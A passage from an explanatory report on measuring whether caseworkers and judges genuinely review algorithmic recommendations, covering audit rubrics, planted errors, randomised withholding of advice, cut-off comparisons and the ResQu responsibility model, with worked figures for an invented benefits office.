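| She had the relevant information | Documents opened, or a screen that displayed the facts in question |
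| She had enough time | Time spent, compared with the shortest plausible time for that type of claim |
| She considered whether the recommendation was right | A reason based on the file, a question to the claimant or a corrected calculation |

A review passes only if it meets all six, so one office-wide problem can make every review fail. For instance, if the system doesn't let caseworkers change a refusal, no review of a refusal passes, however long the caseworker spent on it.

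The last check is the hardest, because a caseworker who reads a file and agrees may write nothing down. The auditor can interview her within a few days and ask which facts decided the claim, without showing her the recommendation. For future audits, the office could require a one-line reason for acceptances as well as overrides. This would also remove some of the extra work that discourages caseworkers from disagreeing.

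Two raters should judge every case without seeing each other's answers. They should not know whether the claimant later won an appeal, since that would tempt them to fail any review that led to a wrong outcome, even if the caseworker had been careful. A correct outcome doesn't show that the caseworker was careful either, because careless caseworkers are often right.

Suppose the raters examine 400 of the invented office's reviews. Both pass 124, both fail 236, and each passes 20 that the other fails. They agree on 90% of cases, but two raters who each passed 36% of cases at random would agree on about 54%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, adjusts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If kappa had been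 0.3, the auditor would have had to rewrite the rubric and start again.

A third rater settles the 40 disagreements and judges 16 of those reviews genuine, which brings the total to 140 of 400, or 35%. The 95% confidence interval is 35% ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 400), or about 30% to 40%. At 35%, about 1,400 of the 4,000 reviews were genuine. The software closed the other 6,000 cases without any review, so people genuinely reviewed about 1,400 of 10,000 cases, or 14%, with an interval of about 12% to 16%.

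That interval accounts only for sampling error. The share would have been about 12% if the auditor had counted only the 124 reviews that both raters passed, and about 16% if she had counted every review that at least one of them passed. The raters' judgment therefore affects this estimate roughly as much as sampling error does, and a larger sample would reduce only the sampling error.

Some reviews may leave too little evidence for raters to pass or fail them. The raters should mark these "cannot tell" instead of failing them, and the auditor should publish the share genuinely reviewed as a range. If 40 of the 260 failures had belonged in that category, the range would have been 14% to 18%, before allowing for sampling error.

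#### Sampling refusals and approvals separately

An overall figure can hide differences between groups of cases. The ICO found that recruiting managers paid much less attention to low-scoring candidates, so an auditor of recruitment should stratify the sample, which here means sampling each score band separately. In a benefits office, the auditor should at least separate claims the software recommended approving from those it recommended refusing.

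Suppose the 400 reviews in the invented office covered 300 recommended approvals and 100 recommended refusals, in proportion to the 3,000 and 1,000 that caseworkers handled. If 84 of the approvals and 56 of the refusals passed, caseworkers genuinely reviewed 28% of recommended approvals and 56% of recommended refusals. The figure for refusals has a wide interval, about 46% to 66%, because it is based on only 100 cases.

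The auditor could narrow the range for refusals to about 49% to 63% by sampling 200 cases of each kind. But refusals would then make up half of the sample and only a quarter of the caseload. At the same pass rates, 168 of the 400 reviews (42%) would pass, which would overstate the office's performance. She would have to weight the two rates by the caseload, which gives (0.28 × 3,000 + 0.56 × 1,000) ÷ 4,000 = 35%.

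### Planting errors

A review that passes the rubric may still miss a mistake. The auditor can plant wrong recommendations to find out how often caseworkers notice them.

Airports do this with a method called threat image projection. While a security officer looks at X-ray images of passengers' luggage, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. The officer presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then displays a message that the picture was a test, whether or not she spotted it. An officer may never see a real bomb in her career, so an airport could not measure her attention by counting the ones she finds.

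In the invented office, the auditor plants 100 wrong recommendations over a month, and caseworkers catch 45. If they catch real errors at the same rate, and all 120 of their real overrides were correct, they received about 267 real wrong recommendations (120 / 0.45) and missed about 147. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 35% and 55%, so they could have missed anywhere from about 100 to 220.

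Both assumptions could be wrong, and the results are sensitive to them.

| What is true of the real cases | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Got through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 120 overrides were correct, and caseworkers catch 45% of errors | 267 | 120 | 147 |
| Only 90 overrides were correct, and caseworkers catch 45% | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| All 120 overrides were correct, but caseworkers catch only 30% | 400 | 120 | 280 |

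If only 90 of the 120 overrides were correct, the other 30 are mistakes that the caseworkers added, so 140 claims end with the wrong outcome rather than 110. The auditor can test the assumption by giving all 120 files to experienced colleagues who don't know what the software recommended or what the caseworker decided.

It is harder to make planted errors as difficult to spot as real ones. Auditors tend to think of obvious mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero, while real errors may depend on an unusual tenancy or a badly scanned letter. The best source of planted errors is the office's own history, especially recommendations it later had to correct. The auditor should plant wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, and report the catch rate for each type.

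Planting too many errors would distort the test. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which simulated baggage screening in a laboratory, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caseworkers who come across planted errors every hour will probably become more alert than usual. Planting 100 errors among 4,000 real claims seems modest, since it would raise the share of wrong recommendations from about 7% to 9%.

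The catch rate also differs from the share of cases genuinely reviewed. Suppose caseworkers genuinely review 35 of the 100 planted cases and catch 28 of the errors in them, then catch another 17 while glancing at the remaining 65. Their catch rate is 45%, but they genuinely reviewed only 35% of the cases. If the errors are very obvious, an office could have a high catch rate with almost no careful review.

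#### Keeping planted cases harmless

The auditor should use invented claimants and never alter the recommendation in a live claim, because a planted refusal that nobody caught could leave a real claimant without rent money. She can build realistic files from closed cases by changing names, dates and other identifying details.

To keep missed errors from leaving the office, the auditor should keep a sealed list of the planted cases, and the system should automatically hold any letter or payment connected with them. This hold is worth testing before the first planted case goes in. The office should also remove the planted cases from its statistics, since the 45 caught errors would otherwise raise its apparent overrides from 120 to 165.

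Planted cases can still harm real claimants indirectly by taking up caseworkers' time. At 15 minutes each, 100 planted cases would take 25 hours, so the office should add staff time to cover them. Managers should tell caseworkers that tests take place, without revealing which cases are tests, and should promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Otherwise caseworkers may override anything that looks odd, which would raise the catch rate but also lead them to refuse real claims by mistake.

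### Deciding a second time without the recommendation

Blind second decisions use real cases, so they offer a check on planted-error tests. The auditor samples claims where the caseworker accepted the recommendation and gives the files to another caseworker, who sees neither the recommendation nor the original outcome.

If 147 errors got through among the 3,880 accepted recommendations, a random sample of 400 should contain about 15. Finding 30 would suggest that about 290 got through, that caseworkers catch only about 29% of real errors, and that the planted errors were too easy to spot. The method needs large samples, because a count of 15 in 400 is compatible with anything from about 70 to 220 errors among all 3,880.

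A disagreement doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, either. Two careful caseworkers may differ about whether a claimant's relationship counts as living together. If such differences affect 5% of claims, they will produce about 20 disagreements in a sample of 400, more than the 15 real errors the auditor is looking for. She should have two people decide each claim blind. If either disagrees with the original outcome, a senior colleague should decide whether the original was wrong or merely debatable.

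Second decisions test whether the outcome was right, not whether the original caseworker thought about it. If the blind caseworkers confirm 385 of 400 outcomes, the software may be good, and the original caseworkers may still have accepted its output without thinking.

### Experiments on automation bias

Research on the same problem has produced more mixed results than warnings about automation bias might suggest. One of the more encouraging studies resulted from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk, to help them decide whether to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families.

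De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation the tool labelled "mandatory", but they investigated only 66% of such cases, and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

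Staff did better with risks that the tool had underestimated. Among families who received a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They could not have made that distinction from the score on the screen, but they had also listened to the call and could look up the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

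The difference between 66% and 57% is small, and staff still investigated most of the families with a mistaken label. Those investigations weren't necessarily errors, because the calls themselves may have justified them. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. The researchers point out that it would have been unethical to run this study as a randomised trial on real families. But an auditor can look for past faults in her institution's software and study the wrong recommendations they produced, without having to plant any.

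Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three Dutch experiments, participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that pointed the other way. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers think these civil servants were more alert to bias because the experiment took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits.

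These studies used predictive scores from before chat assistants became widespread. More recent work has focused on whether reviewers correct discrimination, with more worrying results. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. One group of professionals decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

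In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants' oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants could still override it in favour of applicants they preferred. Some overrides therefore made outcomes less fair, which is another reason not to treat a high override rate as a sign of good review.

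But the professionals had a reason to follow the generic AI. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic models predicted performance with about 91% to 92% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones. They may therefore have followed discriminatory recommendations deliberately rather than through inattention. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Tests with planted errors could supply that data.

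A University of Washington experiment on hiring had broadly similar results. Its 528 participants repeatedly chose three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. They chose first without any recommendation, then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Kyra Wilson and colleagues reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) that participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates with no advice or neutral advice. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

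The participants in that experiment had no obvious error to find, because any single recommendation of one qualified candidate over another was defensible. The bias appeared only across many choices. An auditor who plants only individual mistakes, such as a miscalculated income, would miss this kind of failure. She should also plant pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name or nationality, with a recommendation to approve one and refuse the other, and give both to the same caseworker on different days.

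## Estimating how far the system's advice changed people's decisions

In the invented benefits office, caseworkers agreed with the software's recommendation in 3,880 of the 4,000 claims they handled in a month. In some of these claims, the caseworker would have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation. In others, the recommendation changed her decision. To find out how many claims were of each kind, an analyst has to estimate what the same caseworker would have decided without the advice.

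Overrides can't show how far the advice changed decisions, because they show only where caseworkers departed from it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes the same problem with data on American judges, which generally don't show what a judge who agreed with the recommendation would have decided without it. Planting errors in the advice doesn't measure the full effect either, because correct or debatable advice can also change a decision.

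### Hiding the recommendation at random

The most reliable method is to show the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases and hide it in the rest. Suppose the invented office does this for a month, with half of the claims in each group. The software still produces and stores a recommendation for every claim, so the analyst can compare claims across the two groups for which it recommended the same outcome. The table applies the results to an ordinary month.

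| Software's recommendation | Claims | Refused with the advice | Refused without it | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 700 (70%) | 220 |
| Approve | 3,000 | 40 (1.3%) | 150 (5%) | 110 |

The advice therefore changed at least 220 + 110 = 330 of the 4,000 decisions, or about 8%. With 2,000 claims in each group, the range from sampling error is roughly 270 to 390.

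The analyst has to keep the two rows separate because the software pushed some claims towards refusal and others towards approval, and these changes partly cancel out in the total. Caseworkers refused 960 claims with the advice and would have refused 850 without it, but the net difference of 110 leaves out most of the decisions the advice changed.

The same thing can happen within a row, so 330 is a net figure. The advice might have led caseworkers to refuse 240 claims they would have approved and to approve 20 they would have refused. The difference in the first row would still be 220, although the advice had changed 260 decisions. 330 is the exact number of changed decisions only if the advice changed decisions in just one direction within each row.

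The advice could have changed at most 570 decisions. Caseworkers would have disagreed with the software on 450 claims without the advice (300 it recommended refusing and 150 it recommended approving), and they disagreed on 120 with it. The total would reach 570 only if all 450 disagreements turned into agreement and all 120 overrides were reactions against the advice. That seems unlikely, since most caseworkers who override a recommendation would probably have disagreed with it anyway, so the true number is probably much nearer 330.

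On these figures, the advice changed caseworkers' decisions in between 330 and 450 of the 3,880 cases where they agreed with it, or 9% to 12%. This estimate and the audit's finding that only 35% of reviews were genuine can both be true. If most claims are straightforward, a caseworker who accepts a recommendation without reading the file will usually reach the decision she would have made after reading it, so the advice replaces her review without changing the outcome.

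### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers have run this experiment in American courts with the Public Safety Assessment, which uses arrested people's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as requiring cash bail or releasing the person on a signed promise to return.

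In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the tool's assessment only for even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The judge released 705 people on a signed promise in each group, or about 75%. These totals alone show no sign that the tool influenced the judge's decisions.

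Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, sorted a slightly updated version of the data by what the tool recommended. Where it recommended cash bail, the judge imposed bail in 149 of 344 cases (43%) without seeing the recommendation and in 173 of 335 (52%) after seeing it. Where it recommended release, the judge imposed bail in 89 of 599 cases (15%) without seeing the recommendation and in 70 of 613 (11%) after seeing it. The tool made the judge harsher in the first group and more lenient in the second, so the overall bail rate barely changed. The judge's overall agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points.

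*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later trial in four Utah counties, which covered 9,855 first arrests, over five times as many cases as the earlier trial. Utah judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing, so one might expect the assessment to influence them more. The table shows the proportion of cases in which the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation.

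| Place and recommendation | Judge had not seen it | Judge had seen it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dane County, cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Dane County, release | 85% | 89% |
| Utah, release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, anything other than release | 85% | 84% |

In both places the tool changed at least 5% of decisions. In Utah, almost all the measurable change came from judges releasing people they would otherwise have required to pay bail. Judges who saw a recommendation to release still imposed bail 72% of the time. An office whose staff rejected the software's advice that often would have little reason to worry about rubber-stamping.

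The upper limit is much less informative here than in the invented office, because random withholding gives a narrow range only when people rarely disagree with the system. Dane County's judge disagreed with the tool so often, with or without the printout, that the printout could in theory have changed about half of the decisions. The judge would have had to react against the advice in a great many cases, which is hard to believe, but the experiment alone can't rule it out.

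An average over all cases can also understate the influence on some of them. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full Dane County trial, which ran until the end of 2019, and describes the overall shift towards the recommendations as modest. Yet among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, officials released 45% on a signed promise when the tool was available and 58% when it wasn't. The tool therefore changed the decision for at least 13 in every 100 of those people.

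The trial measured the effect of the whole printout, not just the recommendation. The printout also listed the criminal history behind the scores, and according to Danser and colleagues, prosecutors and defence lawyers could see the printout too. A judge may have changed a decision because of a past conviction listed there, or because a lawyer argued from the score. To measure the effect of the recommendation alone, an office should give caseworkers the same facts in both groups and hide only the proposed outcome in one.

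The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system, so these percentages may not apply to a language model that explains its proposals in fluent paragraphs. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County cases as a replacement for the judge, so their result does not measure how far a judge would have followed its advice.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

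An analyst can sometimes use old records to estimate how much advice influenced decisions, without hiding any advice. Suppose the invented office's software scores each claim from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing those that score 60 or more. Claims that score 59 and 60 are nearly identical, but the software recommends refusing only those at 60. If caseworkers refuse 35% of claims at 59 and 55% at 60, the recommendation probably explains most of the gap.

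This method is called regression discontinuity. The analyst fits a line to the refusal rate on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. If the refusal rate normally rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, the recommendation accounts for 19 of the 20 percentage points.

The comparison fails if staff can move cases across the cut-off, as Polish counsellors did with some homeless people, because cases just on either side may then differ in ways the score doesn't record. An unusual cluster of cases on one side of the cut-off is a warning sign.

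The method also fails if anything else changes at the same score. For example, claims scoring 60 and above might go to senior caseworkers, who refuse more claims whatever the software proposes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on bail in Kentucky that faced this problem. After June 2011, lenient bail was recommended for people at the top of the moderate-risk band, but not for people with similar scores at the bottom of the high-risk band. The risk label changed at that point too, so the researchers compared the jump there after June 2011 with the jump before it, when the labels existed without the recommendation.

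Lenient recommendations increased the use of lenient bail by about 50%, even though the underlying predictions had not changed. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime if a recommendation supported the release. Caseworkers might feel the same about approving a claim that later turns out to be fraudulent. If so, an office could leave more of the decision to its caseworkers by showing them the software's analysis without a proposed outcome.

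The best-known study of this kind is by the economist Bo Cowgill, who in 2018 examined decisions around the boundaries between risk classes in COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that Cowgill found a "non-trivial effect", but says it is unclear whether his analysis corrected a processing error in the data. This is some evidence that the class label influenced bail decisions, but too little to estimate what percentage of them it changed.

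Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) also studied bail in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, yet judges often overrode the recommendation. A large jump at the cut-off therefore doesn't rule out a good deal of independent judgment.

Even a well-run comparison of this kind covers only cases near the cut-off. These are often the most finely balanced, so advice may change a larger share of them than of other cases. The invented office can infer almost nothing about claims that score 95 from a 20-point gap at a score of 60.

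The cut-off can also be a date. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared people booked into jail just before and just after a Texas county adopted a risk score. After the change, more people were released without paying and fewer stayed in detention, and poor defendants seemed to account for most of the difference. The analyst has to check that the county didn't appoint a new judge or change its bail rules in the same weeks.

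### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave judges a risk score to consider when sentencing people for certain nonviolent offences. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they had aims the score didn't cover. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges responded with longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores, and that they appeared to use the scores less over time.

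That decline suggests that a single measurement of influence may not stay accurate for years. Staff may come to trust a system more, as warnings about automation bias suggest, or they may lose interest in it, and only repeated measurement would show which.

Judges in Virginia and Kentucky also differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). If half of the invented office's caseworkers copied the software and the other half ignored it, the average effect could look the same as if everyone gave it moderate weight. But whether a person decided a given claim would depend on which caseworker handled it.

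Influence can also differ between groups of defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research in which Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. When the tool recommended leniency, it had less influence on decisions about Black defendants, who were worse off because judges relied more on their own discretion. An institution should therefore measure the effect of the system's advice separately for each group, as well as for each type of recommendation.

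### Deciding first and seeing the advice afterwards

A third method shows each person's movement directly. The caseworker records her own answer, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. When the answer is a number, researchers often summarise the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a caseworker estimates a self-employed claimant's monthly income at £1,000. The software then shows £1,400, and she revises her estimate to £1,300. Her estimate moved £300 of the £400 towards the software's figure, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

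The formula doesn't work if her first answer already matches the advice, because the gap it divides by is zero. It can also give extreme values when the gap is tiny. If she starts £2 away from the software's figure and then changes her answer by £10 because she has spotted another payslip, the weight is 5 or −5, depending on the direction of the change. The analyst should set a minimum gap before looking at the results and report how many cases fell below it.

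For a decision to approve or refuse, the equivalent is the proportion of initial disagreements in which the caseworker switches to the software's answer. Suppose the invented office tries this on 400 claims, and the caseworkers' initial decisions differ from the software's advice on 45. After seeing the advice, they switch on 33 and keep their original decision on 12. The advice therefore changes 73% of the decisions where they first disagreed, and 8% of all decisions. These proportions match those in the withholding experiment.

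This method also detects people who move away from the advice, so the analyst isn't limited to a lower bound. But it changes how people work. A caseworker who must write down a first answer before seeing the advice has to read the file, and may then defend what she wrote. Both would make the software look less influential than it is on an ordinary day, when its recommendation is already on the screen as she opens the claim. If she knows that advice is coming, though, she may give a careless first answer and rely on the software, which would make it look more influential.

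An office could run both experiments to find out. If hiding the recommendation gives an estimate of 330 decisions changed by the advice each month, and having caseworkers decide first gives an estimate of 150, the order of work probably makes a difference. Managers who want caseworkers to rely less on the software would then have a reason to keep having them decide before they see its recommendation.

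### What the comparisons miss

All three methods rely on people's independent judgment as a baseline, and that judgment can weaken after years of working with a system. Suppose the invented office repeats its withholding experiment after five years. Caseworkers now refuse 88% of the claims that the software would refuse, even when they can't see its recommendation, because they have learned what it tends to reject. The measured effect on those claims falls from 220 to 40 a month, although the software may have more influence than before.

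The best time to run an experiment that withholds the advice in randomly chosen cases is when the system is new, as it was in Dane County. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would print the PSA risk assessment for all eligible defendants in custody, which left no comparison group. An institution could instead keep withholding the advice in a small random share of cases, say 2%.

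Even then, the same caseworkers would see the advice in all their other cases and could apply what they learned from it to the cases without it. Imai and colleagues had to assume that seeing the assessment in one Dane County case didn't affect the judge's decision in another. They considered this reasonable because they used only each person's first arrest, and they found some evidence for the assumption. It becomes harder to defend the longer people work with a tool.

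Withholding advice may also be wrong when the advice protects people from serious harm. Nobody should hide a warning that a claimant is at risk of losing her home to see whether the caseworker would have noticed. A trial is easier to justify when it is unclear whether the advice helps, as with many new systems, provided that someone monitors the results and can stop the trial early. Asking caseworkers to record a decision before they see the advice avoids most of the problem, because they still see the advice in every case before the outcome takes effect.

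Finally, advice affects how caseworkers divide their attention among claims, and withholding it on individual claims doesn't remove this effect. They may hurry through claims that come with a recommendation and spend the time they save on those that don't. They would then decide the unaided claims more carefully than they could if they had to handle every claim without the software.

The experiments also leave out some cases. The Utah trial excluded people who had records from other states that the software couldn't read, because it couldn't score them. In the invented office, an experiment on what caseworkers see can't show how they would have decided the 6,000 claims that the software closed by itself.

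## Calculating a person's share of a joint decision

An institution can measure how many decisions its software changes by hiding the software's advice in some cases, but few institutions will run that experiment. Several formulas instead divide each decision between the person and the machine, and some need only the records an office already keeps. These formulas can give the same caseworker very different scores, because a person's "share" of a decision can mean several things.

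The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model is the formula that best fits office records. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) defines the human share as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once someone knows the machine's output, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. "Responsibility" here means causal contribution, not moral responsibility.

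### Uncertainty in bits

The model measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit, an outcome with a one in four chance has two bits, and a certain outcome has none.

Suppose someone has to guess how a claim ended after a caseworker at the invented benefits office reviewed it. She knows only that 960 of the 4,000 reviewed claims, or 24%, ended in refusal. A refusal would have a surprise of 2.059 bits and an approval 0.396 bits. If Z stands for the outcome, the total uncertainty is

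H(Z) = 0.24 × 2.059 + 0.76 × 0.396 ≈ 0.795 bits

Now someone tells her what the software recommended, written Y. Most of her uncertainty disappears, because caseworkers usually agree with it.

| Software's recommendation | Claims | Overrides | Uncertainty left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 0.402 bits |
| Approve | 3,000 | 40 (1.3%) | 0.102 bits |

The average over all the claims is

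H(Z|Y) = (1,000 × 0.402 + 3,000 × 0.102) ÷ 4,000 ≈ 0.177 bits

The human share is H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z) = 0.177 ÷ 0.795 ≈ 0.22. Douer and Meyer assume no random noise inside the combined system, so any variation in the outcome that the machine's recommendation doesn't explain must come from the person. The share is 0 if the recommendations fully determine the outcomes, and 1 if the outcomes are independent of them.

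### Why 3% of overrides gives a share of 22%

The person's share is much higher than the override rate mainly because rare events count for more in the calculation. After a recommendation to refuse, an approval has a surprise of 3.6 bits and a refusal only 0.12 bits. The 120 overrides therefore account for about three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty.

The share also depends on the total uncertainty in the outcomes. If the software had recommended refusing half of the claims and caseworkers had overridden 3% of each kind of recommendation, the share would have been 0.19. If it had recommended refusing only 5%, the same override rate would have given a share of 0.50, because nearly all claims would have been approved, leaving little uncertainty to divide. Two offices whose caseworkers override recommendations at the same rate can therefore have very different shares, so the figure is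 a poor basis for ranking offices.

When the invented office hid the recommendations at random, it found that they had changed only about 8% of decisions, so 0.22 does not mean that the software determined the other 78%.

### The last word and a small share

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. An operator then decides whether to attack, and can overrule the machine in either direction. The most important factor is how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two groups.

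They calculated the share for a perfectly rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and wants the same outcomes. If the machine's ability is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. The operator still makes the final decision on every attack, but has little reason to overrule the machine. If the machine's ability is less than a third of the operator's, the operator's share is almost 100%.

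When the operator and the machine are equally able, the operator's share is about 40% to 60% if both are good at the task and 60% to 80% if both are poor. In the second case, the operator relies mostly on her own judgment because the machine adds little, so a high share can result from a poor machine.

The operator's share also rises if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With a machine three times as able as the operator, the share was under 10% when the operator's and designers' thresholds for attacking were similar. It rose to 40–50% when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten, because a rational operator relies less on a machine built to different priorities.

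The model gives the operator the same share whether the machine waits for her approval or attacks unless she stops it, provided she has time to decide. Other definitions treat these two arrangements as fundamentally different. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a person is in the loop only if the process can't produce a decision without her. A caseworker who must click "accept" before any refusal goes out meets that definition in every claim, but the model gives her a share of zero if she always clicks it.

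Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found that a control-room operator in an Israeli cheese factory had a share of zero in decisions about flushing milk containers. An alert tells the operator that a container is empty, and the operator then starts flushing it with detergent. The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, while going to check an empty one costs 750. An operator who wants to minimise losses should therefore flush after every alert.

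That share of zero describes an ideal operator, and one who sometimes climbed the ladder to look inside would have a larger share. Douer and colleagues also asked five employees about an invented incident in which the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. Four, including the chief financial officer, held the operator fully responsible, but the fifth, an operator, disagreed. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, and some of the employees may have been thinking of the operator's duties rather than how much the operator contributed to causing the loss.

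### Predicted, measured and felt shares

People are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions in a laboratory. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A red or green square showed the output of a classification system. Half of the students had a harder task because their good and defective items were more similar in length. Every student judged 100 items with a good system and 100 with a poor one.

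In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task using two good systems. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it showed red for 80% of items, and it was right about only half of those.

| Student's ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
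| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Poor | Good, same priorities (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| Poor | Good, different priorities (second experiment) | 73% | 85% |

Across these six groups, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98. But a correlation can be high even if the predictions are far too low, and in two groups the measured share was more than three times the predicted one. Both were groups of students with poor ability using a good system with the same priorities. They overestimated themselves and relied on the system too little. In the first experiment, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the square. Their larger share made the decisions worse, so an institution should not treat a high share as a goal in itself.

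The students also rated how much they had contributed. The average ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured shares, which suggests asking staff could be a quick first check. However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual contribution. The students also learned after each item whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker may never find out.

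### Testing the share on different caseworkers

The formula uses only the pattern of recommendations and outcomes, not the reasons behind them. Its results for different kinds of caseworker in the invented office show how much this leaves out.

| How caseworkers handle the 4,000 claims | Human share |
|---|---:|
| They correct 80 wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals | 0.22 |
| They override the same numbers of each kind, chosen at random | 0.22 |
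| They read every file and independently reach the software's answer each time | 0 |
| They accept every recommendation unread | 0 |
| They do the opposite of every recommendation | 0 |
| They ignore the software and toss a coin | About 1 |

If the caseworkers approved every claim, there would be no uncertainty in the outcomes, so the formula would divide zero by zero and give no result.

Douer and Meyer have a partial reply to the third row. The model measures a person's *unique* contribution, and a caseworker who always reaches the same answer as the software adds nothing to the outcomes. That measure is reasonable for an engineer deciding whether a process needs a person, but it is much less helpful to a claimant who wants to know whether anyone considered her case, because the third and fourth rows have the same score.

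The random overrides are harder to defend. The weapon example assumes a rational operator, who wouldn't override at random, but real caseworkers may be careless. The office would have to check the quality of the overrides separately.

The calculation for the invented office also simplifies the general model, which accounts for everything the machine measured as well as its recommendation. Including those measurements can lower the human share. Suppose the software reads a one-off redundancy payment on a payslip and wrongly treats it as regular income, and the caseworkers correct this every time. Anyone with the software's data could predict those corrections, so under the general formula they would add nothing to the human share, even though the claimants would have been refused without them.

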